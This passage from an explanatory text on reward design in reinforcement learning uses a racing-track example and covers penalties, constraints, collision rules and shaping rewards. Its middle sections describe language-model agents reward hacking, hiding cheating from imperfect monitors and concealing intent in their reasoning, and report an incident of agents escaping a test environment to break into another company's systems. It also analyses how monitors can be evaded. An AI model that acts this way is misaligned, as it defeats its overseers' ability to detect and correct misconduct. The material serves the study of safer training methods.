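The comparison is also uneven, since the cars differed and the Sarthe result comes with no spread across training runs. Even so, a designer who had tested only on Maggiore might have concluded that the penalty helped learning and that cutting was not a real danger. Removing a penalty on one track is a poor test of what an agent will do on another.

The agent needs a penalty at the moment it leaves the track because the game's own punishment for cutting takes effect later. A penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones and so loses progress. But with this agent's discount factor, a loss 30 seconds after the cut would count for only about 4 per cent of its full value. Even if the game had applied its penalties during training, the agent would have had little reason to avoid them.

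The penalty made the agent leave the track less often but did not stop it entirely. When Gran Turismo Sophy raced four leading human players at Sarthe in October 2021, both sides received several small penalties for exceeding the track limits, mainly in the final chicane, where the agent's penalty during training was twice the usual size.

### Ending the episode at the edge

If the episode ends as soon as the car leaves the track, no lap with a cut can reach the finish line, but the agent can also gain by leaving the track early. On the imaginary track, the agent loses a point every second, so driving off after 2 seconds gives a return of −2, while the best legal lap gives −50. The agent will learn to drive straight onto the grass. This is worse than the original shortcut, because an agent that cuts the infield at least finishes its laps.

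The designer therefore needs an exit penalty E as well. For the legal lap to win,

−2 − E < −50, which means E > 48

If the car could leave the track in less than 2 seconds, the threshold would be closer to 50, so any penalty above 50 is enough whatever the exit time. An agent that cannot yet finish a lap needs a larger penalty, because staying on the track earns it −100 rather than −50.

With a progress reward, by contrast, ending the episode when the car leaves the track encourages the agent to stay on it. In a 100-second episode, a skilled legal driver earns 2,000 points, while a car that drives off after 2 seconds has earned about 40. Losing the remaining points is enough of a deterrent that the designer doesn't need an exit penalty. This is a good reason to pair early ending with a reward that is positive for good driving.

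Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that penalties can lead an agent to end the episode as soon as possible, while bonuses can lead it to put off the end to collect more of them. The track reward in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is +1 on the track and −2 off it. If the designer of the imaginary track adds these amounts per second to the time penalty, the lap with the cut returns −46 + 44.5 − 3 = −4.5. Every legal lap returns exactly 0, and so does parking on the tarmac until time runs out. The agent no longer has a reason to take the shortcut, but it has no reason to hurry either. Leng and colleagues avoid this by rewarding speed separately.

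Subosits and colleagues end the episode early only for serious mistakes. A car that goes slightly off the track loses its progress reward and receives the speed-dependent penalty, but can drive back on. The episode ends, with a further penalty, only if the car goes too far off or stops. At Fuji Speedway, the agent's best lap averaged 96.63 seconds over four training runs, compared with 98.38 for the professional driver. The combination can therefore work, but we can't tell from these times how much the early ending contributed.

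A margin like this also lets the agent practise getting back onto the track. If every episode ends at the edge, an agent that keeps leaving at the first bend never reaches the second. Subosits and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each episode at a random point on the circuit.

### A limit instead of a price

Both methods so far require the designer to find a number that is high enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states how much of the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, and the algorithm looks for the price. The problem becomes

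maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected return, J_C(π) is its expected cost, measured separately from the return, and d is the allowance for that cost. On the imaginary track, the return is still minus the lap time, and the cost is the seconds spent off the track per lap. The allowance might be 0.1 seconds, to leave room for small slips.

The most common way to solve such a problem combines the two quantities into one, called the Lagrangian:

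L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, the multiplier, is never negative and plays the same part as the price p. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. The agent trains on its ordinary reward minus λ times the cost. At intervals the program compares the measured cost with the allowance and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

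where η is the step size. The price rises while the car is off the track for longer than allowed, and falls while it is off for less. The designer does not need to know that the cut saves 4 seconds.

Suppose the step size is 0.5, λ starts at 0 and changes after every lap, and the agent always drives whichever kind of lap scores higher under the current λ. Each lap with a cut exceeds the allowance by 1.4 seconds, so it raises λ by 0.7. Each legal lap is 0.1 seconds under the allowance, so it lowers λ by 0.05.

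| Update | Lap just driven | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut | 0.70 |
| 2 | Cut | 1.40 |
| 3 | Cut | 2.10 |
| 4 | Cut | 2.80 |
| 5 | Legal | 2.75 |
| 6 | Legal | 2.70 |
| 7 | Legal | 2.65 |
| 8 | Cut | 3.35 |

On the fourth update the multiplier rises above 2.67, the level at which cutting the infield stops increasing the agent's total reward, and the agent switches to legal laps. After three legal laps the multiplier has fallen to 2.65, and cutting increases the total reward again. One more cut raises the multiplier to 3.35, and it takes fourteen legal laps to fall back to 2.65. From then on the agent cuts the infield once every fifteen laps. Each cut takes it off the track for 1.5 seconds, so it averages 1.5/15 = 0.1 seconds off the track per lap, exactly the limit.

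A better update rule would not fix this, because cutting on one lap in fifteen is the best policy for the constraint as written. It lowers the average lap to 49.73 seconds and respects the limit. The limit applies to an average, so the agent can commit one large violation by staying under the limit on the other laps. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that doesn't.

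An allowance of zero would close the gap. The multiplier would climb to 3.0 in four updates and stay there. But every accidental slip would raise it further, and nothing would ever lower it. The designer could instead count only the time off the track beyond the first 0.1 seconds of each lap, and set the allowance for that excess to zero. Small slips would then go unpenalized. A lap with the cut would count as 1.4 seconds, so the multiplier would have to exceed 4/1.4, or about 2.86, to deter the cut. It would reach 3.5 on the fifth update and would not fall during legal laps.

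### Keeping the multiplier steady

A real agent takes time to unlearn the cut, and the penalty keeps rising meanwhile. If the agent on the imaginary track, with the original allowance of 0.1 seconds, drove ten more laps with the cut after λ reached 2.8, λ would climb to 9.8. It would then take 143 legal laps for λ to fall below 2.67. For most of that time the penalty would be far too high, giving the agent reason to stay needlessly far from the edge of the track.

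This swing is a well-known weakness of the method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the multiplier reacts late, penalising first too little and then too much, so the policy alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the multiplier's value partway through training may produce an unsafe policy, which makes the method a poor choice where safety matters during training. For a simulated racing car, a few illegal laps in training do no harm, but the designer may save the policy when the multiplier happens to be low.

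A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less but also adjust more slowly. With η = 0.05, the agent on the imaginary track would need 39 laps with the cut, rather than four, before the multiplier passed 2.67. Leng and colleagues set the learning rate for their multipliers to half that of the policy, and averaged the measured cost over the last 40 steps so that one bad step would not change the multipliers much.

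*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats setting the multiplier as a control problem. The standard update only adds up past errors, so the penalty rises late and stays high after the violation has ended. The paper adds two terms, which respond to the size of the current violation and to how the cost is changing. This damped the oscillations and set a new best result on Safety Gym, a standard set of test tasks.

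Two papers from 2026 develop this approach further. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the standard update and the one by Stooke and colleagues have the form of special cases of its method. All its tests were in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* learns a separate multiplier for each situation the agent can be in, which makes the oscillation worse. It also adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting.

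A designer with only one shortcut to forbid can more simply use the multiplier just to find the size of the penalty. On the imaginary track, λ keeps returning to about 2.67, so the designer can fix the penalty somewhat above that, say at 3 or 4, and finish training with an ordinary reward. This also removes the incentive to cut on one lap in fifteen, because the agent no longer has an allowance of cuts and the fixed penalty applies to every one.

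### How well constraints work

The case for constraints is stronger when the designer has several things to forbid at once. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a small arena. It also had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

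With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of those agents also did well at reaching the goal. When the lava requirement was added, two of the 49 combinations of weights worked. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A weight that was too low left the requirement unmet, and one that was too high distracted the agent from the goal. The lava requirement was much harder to meet than the marker requirement because the lava was in the agent's way, as the infield is on the race track.

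Roy and colleagues then turned each requirement into a constraint. The cost is 1 at every step where the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the allowance is the share of time for which the behaviour is acceptable. This share is easy to state but can be more generous than it sounds. If the car on the imaginary track had to stay on the tarmac 99 per cent of the time, it could still cut the infield on about one lap in three.

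Each of their constraints worked on its own, but with five at once the agent satisfied them all and failed to reach the goal. It settled into harmless behaviour that it could not improve without breaking a limit, like a car that parks on the tarmac to avoid leaving the track. They therefore added a success constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. While the agent fell short, the multiplier on this constraint also increased the weight of the main reward. With this change, the agent reached the goal and met all five requirements.

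They also had to keep the multipliers from growing without limit. In one test, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this with a feasible requirement. The ordinary multiplier kept growing and learning collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that their sum with the main reward's weight was always 1.

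These results are good evidence that searching for penalty weights by hand becomes impractical as the number of requirements grows. They are weaker evidence that constraints would have done better with equal training, since the agents in the penalty search trained for 3 million steps each and the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. The search also went well with one requirement, which suggests that a designer with one measurable shortcut has less to gain from constraints.

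Racing researchers have begun to use constraints, though not always for track limits. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) trains a car to copy an expert driver who stays within the boundaries. Tiny errors in a fast, tight turn put the car over the boundary, so without a penalty for crossing it, the car needed many rounds of training to copy the expert precisely enough.

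Leng and colleagues put multipliers on two measures of stability, namely how fast the car rotates (its yaw rate) and the angle between where it points and where it is going (its sideslip). They left the track limits in the reward as the +1 and −2 described above. They compared their agent with a plain Lagrangian method and with two standard algorithms that had no constraints, called PPO and DDPG. These are the results on a simulated Berlin street circuit, with the violations adjusted for lap time:

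| Agent | Lap time | Yaw-rate violations | Sideslip violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | 53.9 s | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Plain Lagrangian method | 104.6 s | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| PPO, no constraints | 77.5 s | 16.7 | 3.7 |
| DDPG, no constraints | 63.6 s | 18.7 | 9.0 |

The plain Lagrangian agent was the most stable of the four but took almost twice as long per lap as the fastest. This is consistent with a penalty weight that has risen too high, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the agent by Leng and colleagues also had a racing line to follow and a two-stage training schedule. On a second circuit, where none of the agents had trained, the times were much closer, at 45.5 seconds against 50.1.

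Their own agent was by far the fastest, but it exceeded the stability limit on yaw rate about as often as PPO did, and the limit on sideslip more often. Its constraints evidently did not keep violations low. Adding a multiplier to the training algorithm therefore does not guarantee that the agent respects the limit. The designer still has to measure the finished policy's violations and compare them with the allowance.

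## Penalising misconduct that cannot be measured exactly

A racing game can count how many of a car's tyres are over the white line, but it cannot directly measure whether the car is being driven fairly. In motor sport, judges called stewards review each collision and decide which driver, if any, deserves a penalty, and the rules leave much to their judgement. A designer who wants an agent to race fairly has to replace that judgement with a penalty that a program can compute, which will miss some fouls and punish some clean moves.

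### Collisions and blame

The developers of Gran Turismo Sophy met this problem when they moved from solo laps to races. The game signalled when the agent's car touched another, but not who was at fault. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) says the team first penalised every collision. In tests against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the agent was sometimes too timid, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. A human opponent could have learned to exploit this.

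One reason was that the penalty also covered collisions that opponents caused. The agent could not control their driving, so the safest way to avoid the penalty was to keep away from them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a program to assign blame from labelled examples, but had too few examples. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, drawing on conversations with stewards. Under every version, the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public match, in July 2021, the agent was pushing cars out of the way and blocking them aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify it.

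The final reward added together three penalties:

- a small one for any contact, whoever caused it;
- one for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed;
- on the Circuit de la Sarthe only, one for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

This reward penalised every contact, which closed the loopholes. The any-contact penalty could stay small because the other two penalties covered clear faults. In the July event, the agents incurred two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers incurred one infraction. These counts are too small to show which side drove more cleanly, but the agents avoided disqualification.

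Wurman and colleagues later trained versions of the October 2021 agent without the any-contact penalty, and others with no collision penalties at all. They raced four cars of each version against four copies of the finished agent over seven laps at Sarthe. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, as measured by "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might have earned a penalty. Like the rules the team had abandoned, this count only approximates a steward's judgement. Better evidence comes from the test drivers and stewards, who judged both reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike.

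The any-contact penalty had made early agents timid but worked in the end, which Sony AI credits to the agent's greater skill around other cars and a better choice of training opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in driver caused many collisions when they later raced against the finished agent, while those that trained against collision-prone opponents learned that being near any car was dangerous and kept away. A collision penalty that suits one set of opponents may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

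### What missed and mistaken flags do to a penalty

Suppose the imaginary track has no sensor on the grass. Instead, a monitor examines each finished lap and flags it if the driver seems to have cut across the infield. A flagged lap loses K points, and there is no other penalty. Let d be the probability that the monitor flags a lap with a cut, and f the probability that it flags a legal lap by mistake. For a skilled driver, the expected returns are:

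- lap with a cut: −46 − dK
- legal lap: −50 − fK

The legal lap scores higher when

K > 4/(d − f)

For a novice, whose legal lap returns −90, the 4 becomes 44.

| Cuts flagged | Legal laps flagged | K must exceed, skilled driver | K must exceed, novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 | 44 |
| 25% | 0% | 16 | 176 |
| 25% | 5% | 20 | 220 |
| 5% | 5% | No K is enough | No K is enough |

A monitor that misses three in four corner cuts is still usable, because the designer can quadruple the penalty to keep the expected penalty for each cut the same. But no penalty will discourage cutting if the monitor flags legal laps just as often, because the expected penalty is then the same whether or not the agent cuts corners.

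A high penalty also lowers the reward for legal driving, because some legal laps are flagged by mistake. With f at 5 per cent and K at 220, a legal lap loses 11 points on average. The agent would give up as much as 11 seconds a lap if driving more cautiously prevented these mistaken flags. The racing agent that pulled over and waited is an extreme case of the same trade-off between speed and penalties.

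The table assumes that the monitor catches every kind of cut equally often. Suppose the agent could also drive a less conspicuous cut, which takes a second longer and which the monitor flags only 10 per cent of the time. Let K be 24, comfortably above the 20 that the table requires for a skilled driver:

| Lap | Time | Chance of a flag | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cut | 46 s | 25% | −52.0 |
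| Legal | 50 s | 5% | −51.2 |
| Inconspicuous cut | 47 s | 10% | −49.4 |

The penalty has made the open cut worse than the legal lap, as the designer wanted, but the inconspicuous cut now earns the highest reward. Before the penalty, the agent had no reason to drive it, because the open cut was a second faster. To deter the inconspicuous cut as well, K would have to exceed 3/(0.10 − 0.05), or 60. The share of flagged laps has fallen from 25 to 10 per cent, so a designer watching only the flags would think the penalty was working.

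### Language models and automated monitors

Developers of language-model agents often use monitors of this kind. The monitor, which may be a simple rule or another language model, checks the record of the agent's actions and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. An agent that writes software or operates a computer can break rules in far more ways than a car can leave a track, so a monitor is more likely to miss some kinds of violation.

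*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training against an imperfect monitor can make agents less safe. It assumes that an agent earns positive reward for accomplishing a mission and negative reward when the monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more reward on average than compliance, reward optimisation can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. It can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent reasons towards whatever conclusion earns reward, even if the reward never depends directly on the reasoning.

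Baum doubts that separate alignment training would solve the problem, because an agent that can tell it apart from task training may learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. Further task training could then make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum thinks a better monitor helps but leads to a contest with the agent that developers may have to win every time.

Baum's main example is an incident from July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

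### How far the conclusion follows

Baum starts with the rewards and penalties on the track. If violations earn more reward than following the rules, even after penalties, a method that maximises reward will favour them. But the designer sets the penalty, so it remains open whether violations have to earn more.

Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare random audits are enough to deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives attempts at concealment, the agent cannot learn beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. A person's limited wealth limits how far a fine can deter them, but a developer writes the agent's objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. If erasing the evidence lowers the agent's payoff by less than the violation raises it, no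 penalty deters every type.

They conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived in the July incident. The problem was that the agents expected at worst to be disqualified, which would lose them only the credit for the task, and that the developer had fixed the grader in advance, so it was worth learning about.

Increasing a penalty may also affect training less than expected. Many language models are trained with GRPO, an algorithm that uses a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. *TAP* (2026) points out that this division cancels most of the effect of a larger penalty. In its experiments, most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation when the negative rewards were 4 or 8 times as large.

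The same thing would happen on the imaginary track. For example, a skilled driver might complete a group of eight laps, four legal and four with the open cut, under a monitor that never flags legal laps. If the monitor misses all four cuts, each lap with a cut scores +1 after the division and each legal lap scores −1, whatever K is. If it flags one cut, each legal lap scores +0.08 at K = 20 and +0.34 at K = 160, and this score stays below 0.38 however large K is. If the monitor catches 10 per cent of cuts, about two thirds of such groups contain no flag, and the average update favours cutting at any K, even though a K above 40 would be enough to make legal laps better in expected return. Skipping the division would restore the effect of K, but every flag would then cause a very large update.

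Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when a penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating. In this model, success earns 1 point, and cheating that the monitor detects loses that point. Let d_open and d_hidden be the chances of detection, c the extra cost of hiding, and k the cost of cheating at all. Hiding pays better than cheating openly when

d_open − d_hidden > c

On a task that the agent cannot solve honestly, honest work earns nothing and hidden cheating earns 1 − d_hidden − c − k. If the deductions c and k are small, the monitor has to catch nearly every hidden cheat to remove the incentive to cheat. The developer can add a fine, but it works only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. In Hochberg's main example, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

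The same penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. In the example, the agent cheats covertly whenever it thinks a task has more than an 8 per cent chance of being unsolvable. Hochberg chose these figures for illustration rather than fitting them to data, but they make Baum's conclusion more specific, since most of the risk comes from hard or impossible tasks. Similarly, the novice on the imaginary track needs a penalty 11 times as large as the skilled driver does. The July incident involved 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

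Developers also have remedies other than a bigger penalty. They can repair the test so that cheating earns nothing, much as the designer of a racing task can give no credit for progress made on the grass. They can also reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI began to do after the incident. In Hochberg's simulations, rewarding such reports often failed if the reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty, but nearly always worked if it was there from the start. OpenAI also leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because it worries that penalising flagged samples could teach models to hide misconduct.

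Experiments show that penalties can deter cheating but also hide it. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties reduced cheating in a small model, using a monitor with access to the true labels for which attempts were cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward. Light training against this monitor produced more capable and better-aligned agents. With prolonged training, as Hochberg recounts, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed its intent.

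Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs of coding models. The reward depended on a visible test, and the penalty came from a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A large gap between the share of solutions passing the visible test and the share passing all the tests suggests that the model was gaming the visible one. Gaps above 30 percentage points occurred in 46 of 86 runs at the lowest penalty and in 13 of 90 at the highest, so larger penalties went with better behaviour. However, 75 of the 119 runs whose final probe scores looked good had gaps above 10 points. These results fit Baum's claim that more training *can* reduce safety, but they do not support the stronger claim that it generally does.

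Baum's argument is weakest where it infers an agent's attitude from its behaviour. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* similarly argues that a learner cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that the AI will end up motivated to avoid getting caught. When some violations go undetected in training, an agent that avoids only detection does earn more reward than one that respects the rule. But a racing agent trained with K = 24 would learn the inconspicuous cut without any view of what rules are for. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model also comes to see rules as obstacles.

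There is some evidence that training against a monitor might select for concealment. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) had a second language model judge how genuine a model's reasoning was, and found that motivated reasoning increased over training on every task. The models used it to justify conduct that contradicted their written principles. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments have dominated this debate. Hochberg points out that the July incident does not establish that such training had selected for concealment.

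### Confining what a model learns from flagged cheating

All these penalties make the reward depend on whether the monitor flags an attempt, so an agent earns more reward by avoiding flags. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) uses the flags only to decide which part of the network learns from an attempt. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained language model's parameters (the numbers that training would normally adjust) and add two sets of new neurons throughout the network, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.

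Both adapters are active while the model attempts its tasks. If the monitor does not flag an attempt, training updates both. If the monitor flags it, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

The reward is the same whether or not the monitor flags an attempt, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. However, people will eventually use the model without its forget adapter, and training on these tasks never runs it that way. Ward and colleagues therefore mix in "anchor" tasks, which run with only the retain adapter active and ideally offer no way to cheat.

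The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic puzzles written as code. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one of them.

| Training method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Most attempts |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | About 26%, of a kind the monitor missed |
| Two adapters, but flags ignored | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Near zero |

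Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula for K predicts when the monitor never catches one kind of cheating. A developer relying on the monitor could have concluded that the penalised model did not cheat. With the forget adapter still in place, the GRAFT models cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the adapter was removed, their solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's on a version of the task where cheating was impossible.

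Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments. Penalising or discarding flagged attempts left the model cheating almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method they tried, but it still involved penalties here, because the anchor tasks were the same tasks with a penalty on flagged attempts. Without anchor tasks, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six environments.

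In a third experiment, Qwen3-32B learned by imitation from recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the training labels marked only a fifth of those. Ward and colleagues then tested the trained models on 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues add that ignoring an instruction to cheat may be undesirable, so they treat the result only as evidence that GRAFT can change a model's tendencies.

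It is unclear why deleting the forget adapter should remove cheating that the monitor missed, since those attempts update both adapters. In the arithmetic puzzles, the reason seems to be that the model already earned full reward from detectable cheating and so had little to gain by finding another kind. If so, GRAFT benefited from the same failure to explore that kept Jueng's agents in the pit. This cannot explain the results of the imitation experiment, where the recordings were fixed, or of the toy environments in which the model cheated undetectably throughout training. The forget adapter may have absorbed some of what the model learned from undetected cheating, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

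GRAFT can fail to remove hidden cheating that has too little in common with the cheating the monitor detects. It can also harm performance on the intended task, where it often did worse than a plain penalty. Useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and disappear when it is removed. In some settings, the model came to cheat on every attempt during training, which left no honest attempts to learn from.

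Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so their results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors and tasks with a single exchange. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, likewise describe the evidence as limited to small models and simple monitors, and they do not present GRAFT as a replacement for penalties in every case. A developer with several monitors could use some to set penalties and others to decide which adapter learns, depending on how harmful hidden cheating would be and how much performance the developer can accept losing.

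## Adding hints without paying the agent to go in circles

Penalties can discourage an agent from cutting across the infield, but they do not help it learn to drive the bend. If the reward depends only on time, the agent also gets no useful feedback until it first finishes a lap. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, for steps such as passing a checkpoint or getting closer to the goal. Designers intend these only as hints, but the agent maximizes its total reward, and sometimes it can keep collecting them without ever finishing the task.

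### Bicycles and boats that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

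Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with an agent that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back, so it gains 1 point from each round trip. With no time limit, an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually collects more than the goal is worth.

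OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by making progress, but OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

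In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues rebuilt this problem on a five-by-five grid. A boat should travel clockwise around a square track with four arrow tiles. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. The true objective, which the agent never sees, is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement. Both learning algorithms the researchers tested learned to step on and off an arrow tile instead of completing laps.

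The reward did not favor laps over stepping on and off one tile. A lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off one tile earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, or 4 points every eight steps. Both produce the same sequence of rewards, alternating between +2 and −1, so their returns are equal at any discount factor.

Language models fall into the same loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, GPT-5-mini played the boat race without any training on it. In one episode it moved back and forth between two cells, noted in its reasoning that it had been doing so, and carried on. Models from the Qwen2.5 family, trained on the visible reward, settled on the same loop at every size tested. The two largest ended with about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near zero. The paper attributes this to a failure to explore, but better exploration would probably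 not have helped much, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed proper laps and earned only about 24 points of visible reward.

### Why a bigger finishing bonus does not stop the circling

Suppose a different course has ten checkpoints and a time limit of 300 seconds. The agent gets 1 point each time it passes a checkpoint and 10 points for finishing, so a complete run earns 20 points. If it can circle back over one checkpoint every 5 seconds, it earns 60 points in 300 seconds without finishing the course.

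However large the finishing bonus, the agent's best policy is to circle for as long as possible and finish just in time. With a bonus of 60, a complete run earns 70, which is more than the agent would earn by circling until time runs out. But if the course takes 100 seconds, the agent can circle for 200 seconds, earn 40 points, and then finish for another 70.

A time penalty works better, but only if the designer knows the fastest loop. Circling earns 0.2 points per second here, so any penalty above that rate makes the agent lose points by circling. If the agent then finds a loop that takes 2 seconds, the penalty has to exceed 0.5 points per second.

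The designer could also reward each checkpoint only once. This removes the incentive to loop, provided the program records which checkpoints the car has passed and includes that record in the state. Otherwise the agent cannot distinguish checkpoints that still earn a point from those that do not.

### Shaping rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form of shaping reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. (Here s stands for the whole state, not just the car's position along the centreline.) When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

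F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses that reward when it moves back. By the theorem, adding this extra reward, F, does not change which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof is a short sum. In an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

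The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. This leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or, for an episode of n steps,

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the episode starts and not on what the agent does. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The same holds in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero.

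In Klassen's example, the designer can give successive states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added hints.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Only the potential-based form is therefore safe for a designer who knows nothing about the task. In a particular task, other bonuses may be harmless. For example, an extra point for finishing the lap on the imaginary track is not potential-based, because a car that runs out of time does not get it, but the ranking of the laps stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

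### Why the formula includes the discount factor

A designer might leave out γ and reward the rise in potential. Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9. An agent starts in the lower state, moves to the higher one and returns.

| Move | Without γ in the formula | With γ in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| From 10 to 0, discounted by 0.9 | 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 − 10) = −9 |
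| Round trip | +1 | 0 |

Without γ, the agent gains because the loss comes one step later than the reward and so counts for less. It would collect about 5.3 points by repeating the trip forever. With γ in the formula, the reward for the first move shrinks just enough to match the discounted loss.

This also explains why progress can work as the main reward. Centreline progress is the change in a potential, the car's position, without the factor γ. At γ = 1 the intermediate terms in the sum cancel, so every finished lap on the imaginary track earned 1,000 points under the progress reward, however slow it was. Fuchs and colleagues used a discount factor but left it out of the progress formula, so faster driving earned more. If they had included it, every policy would have had the same return and the agent would have had nothing to learn.

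### A potential for the imaginary track

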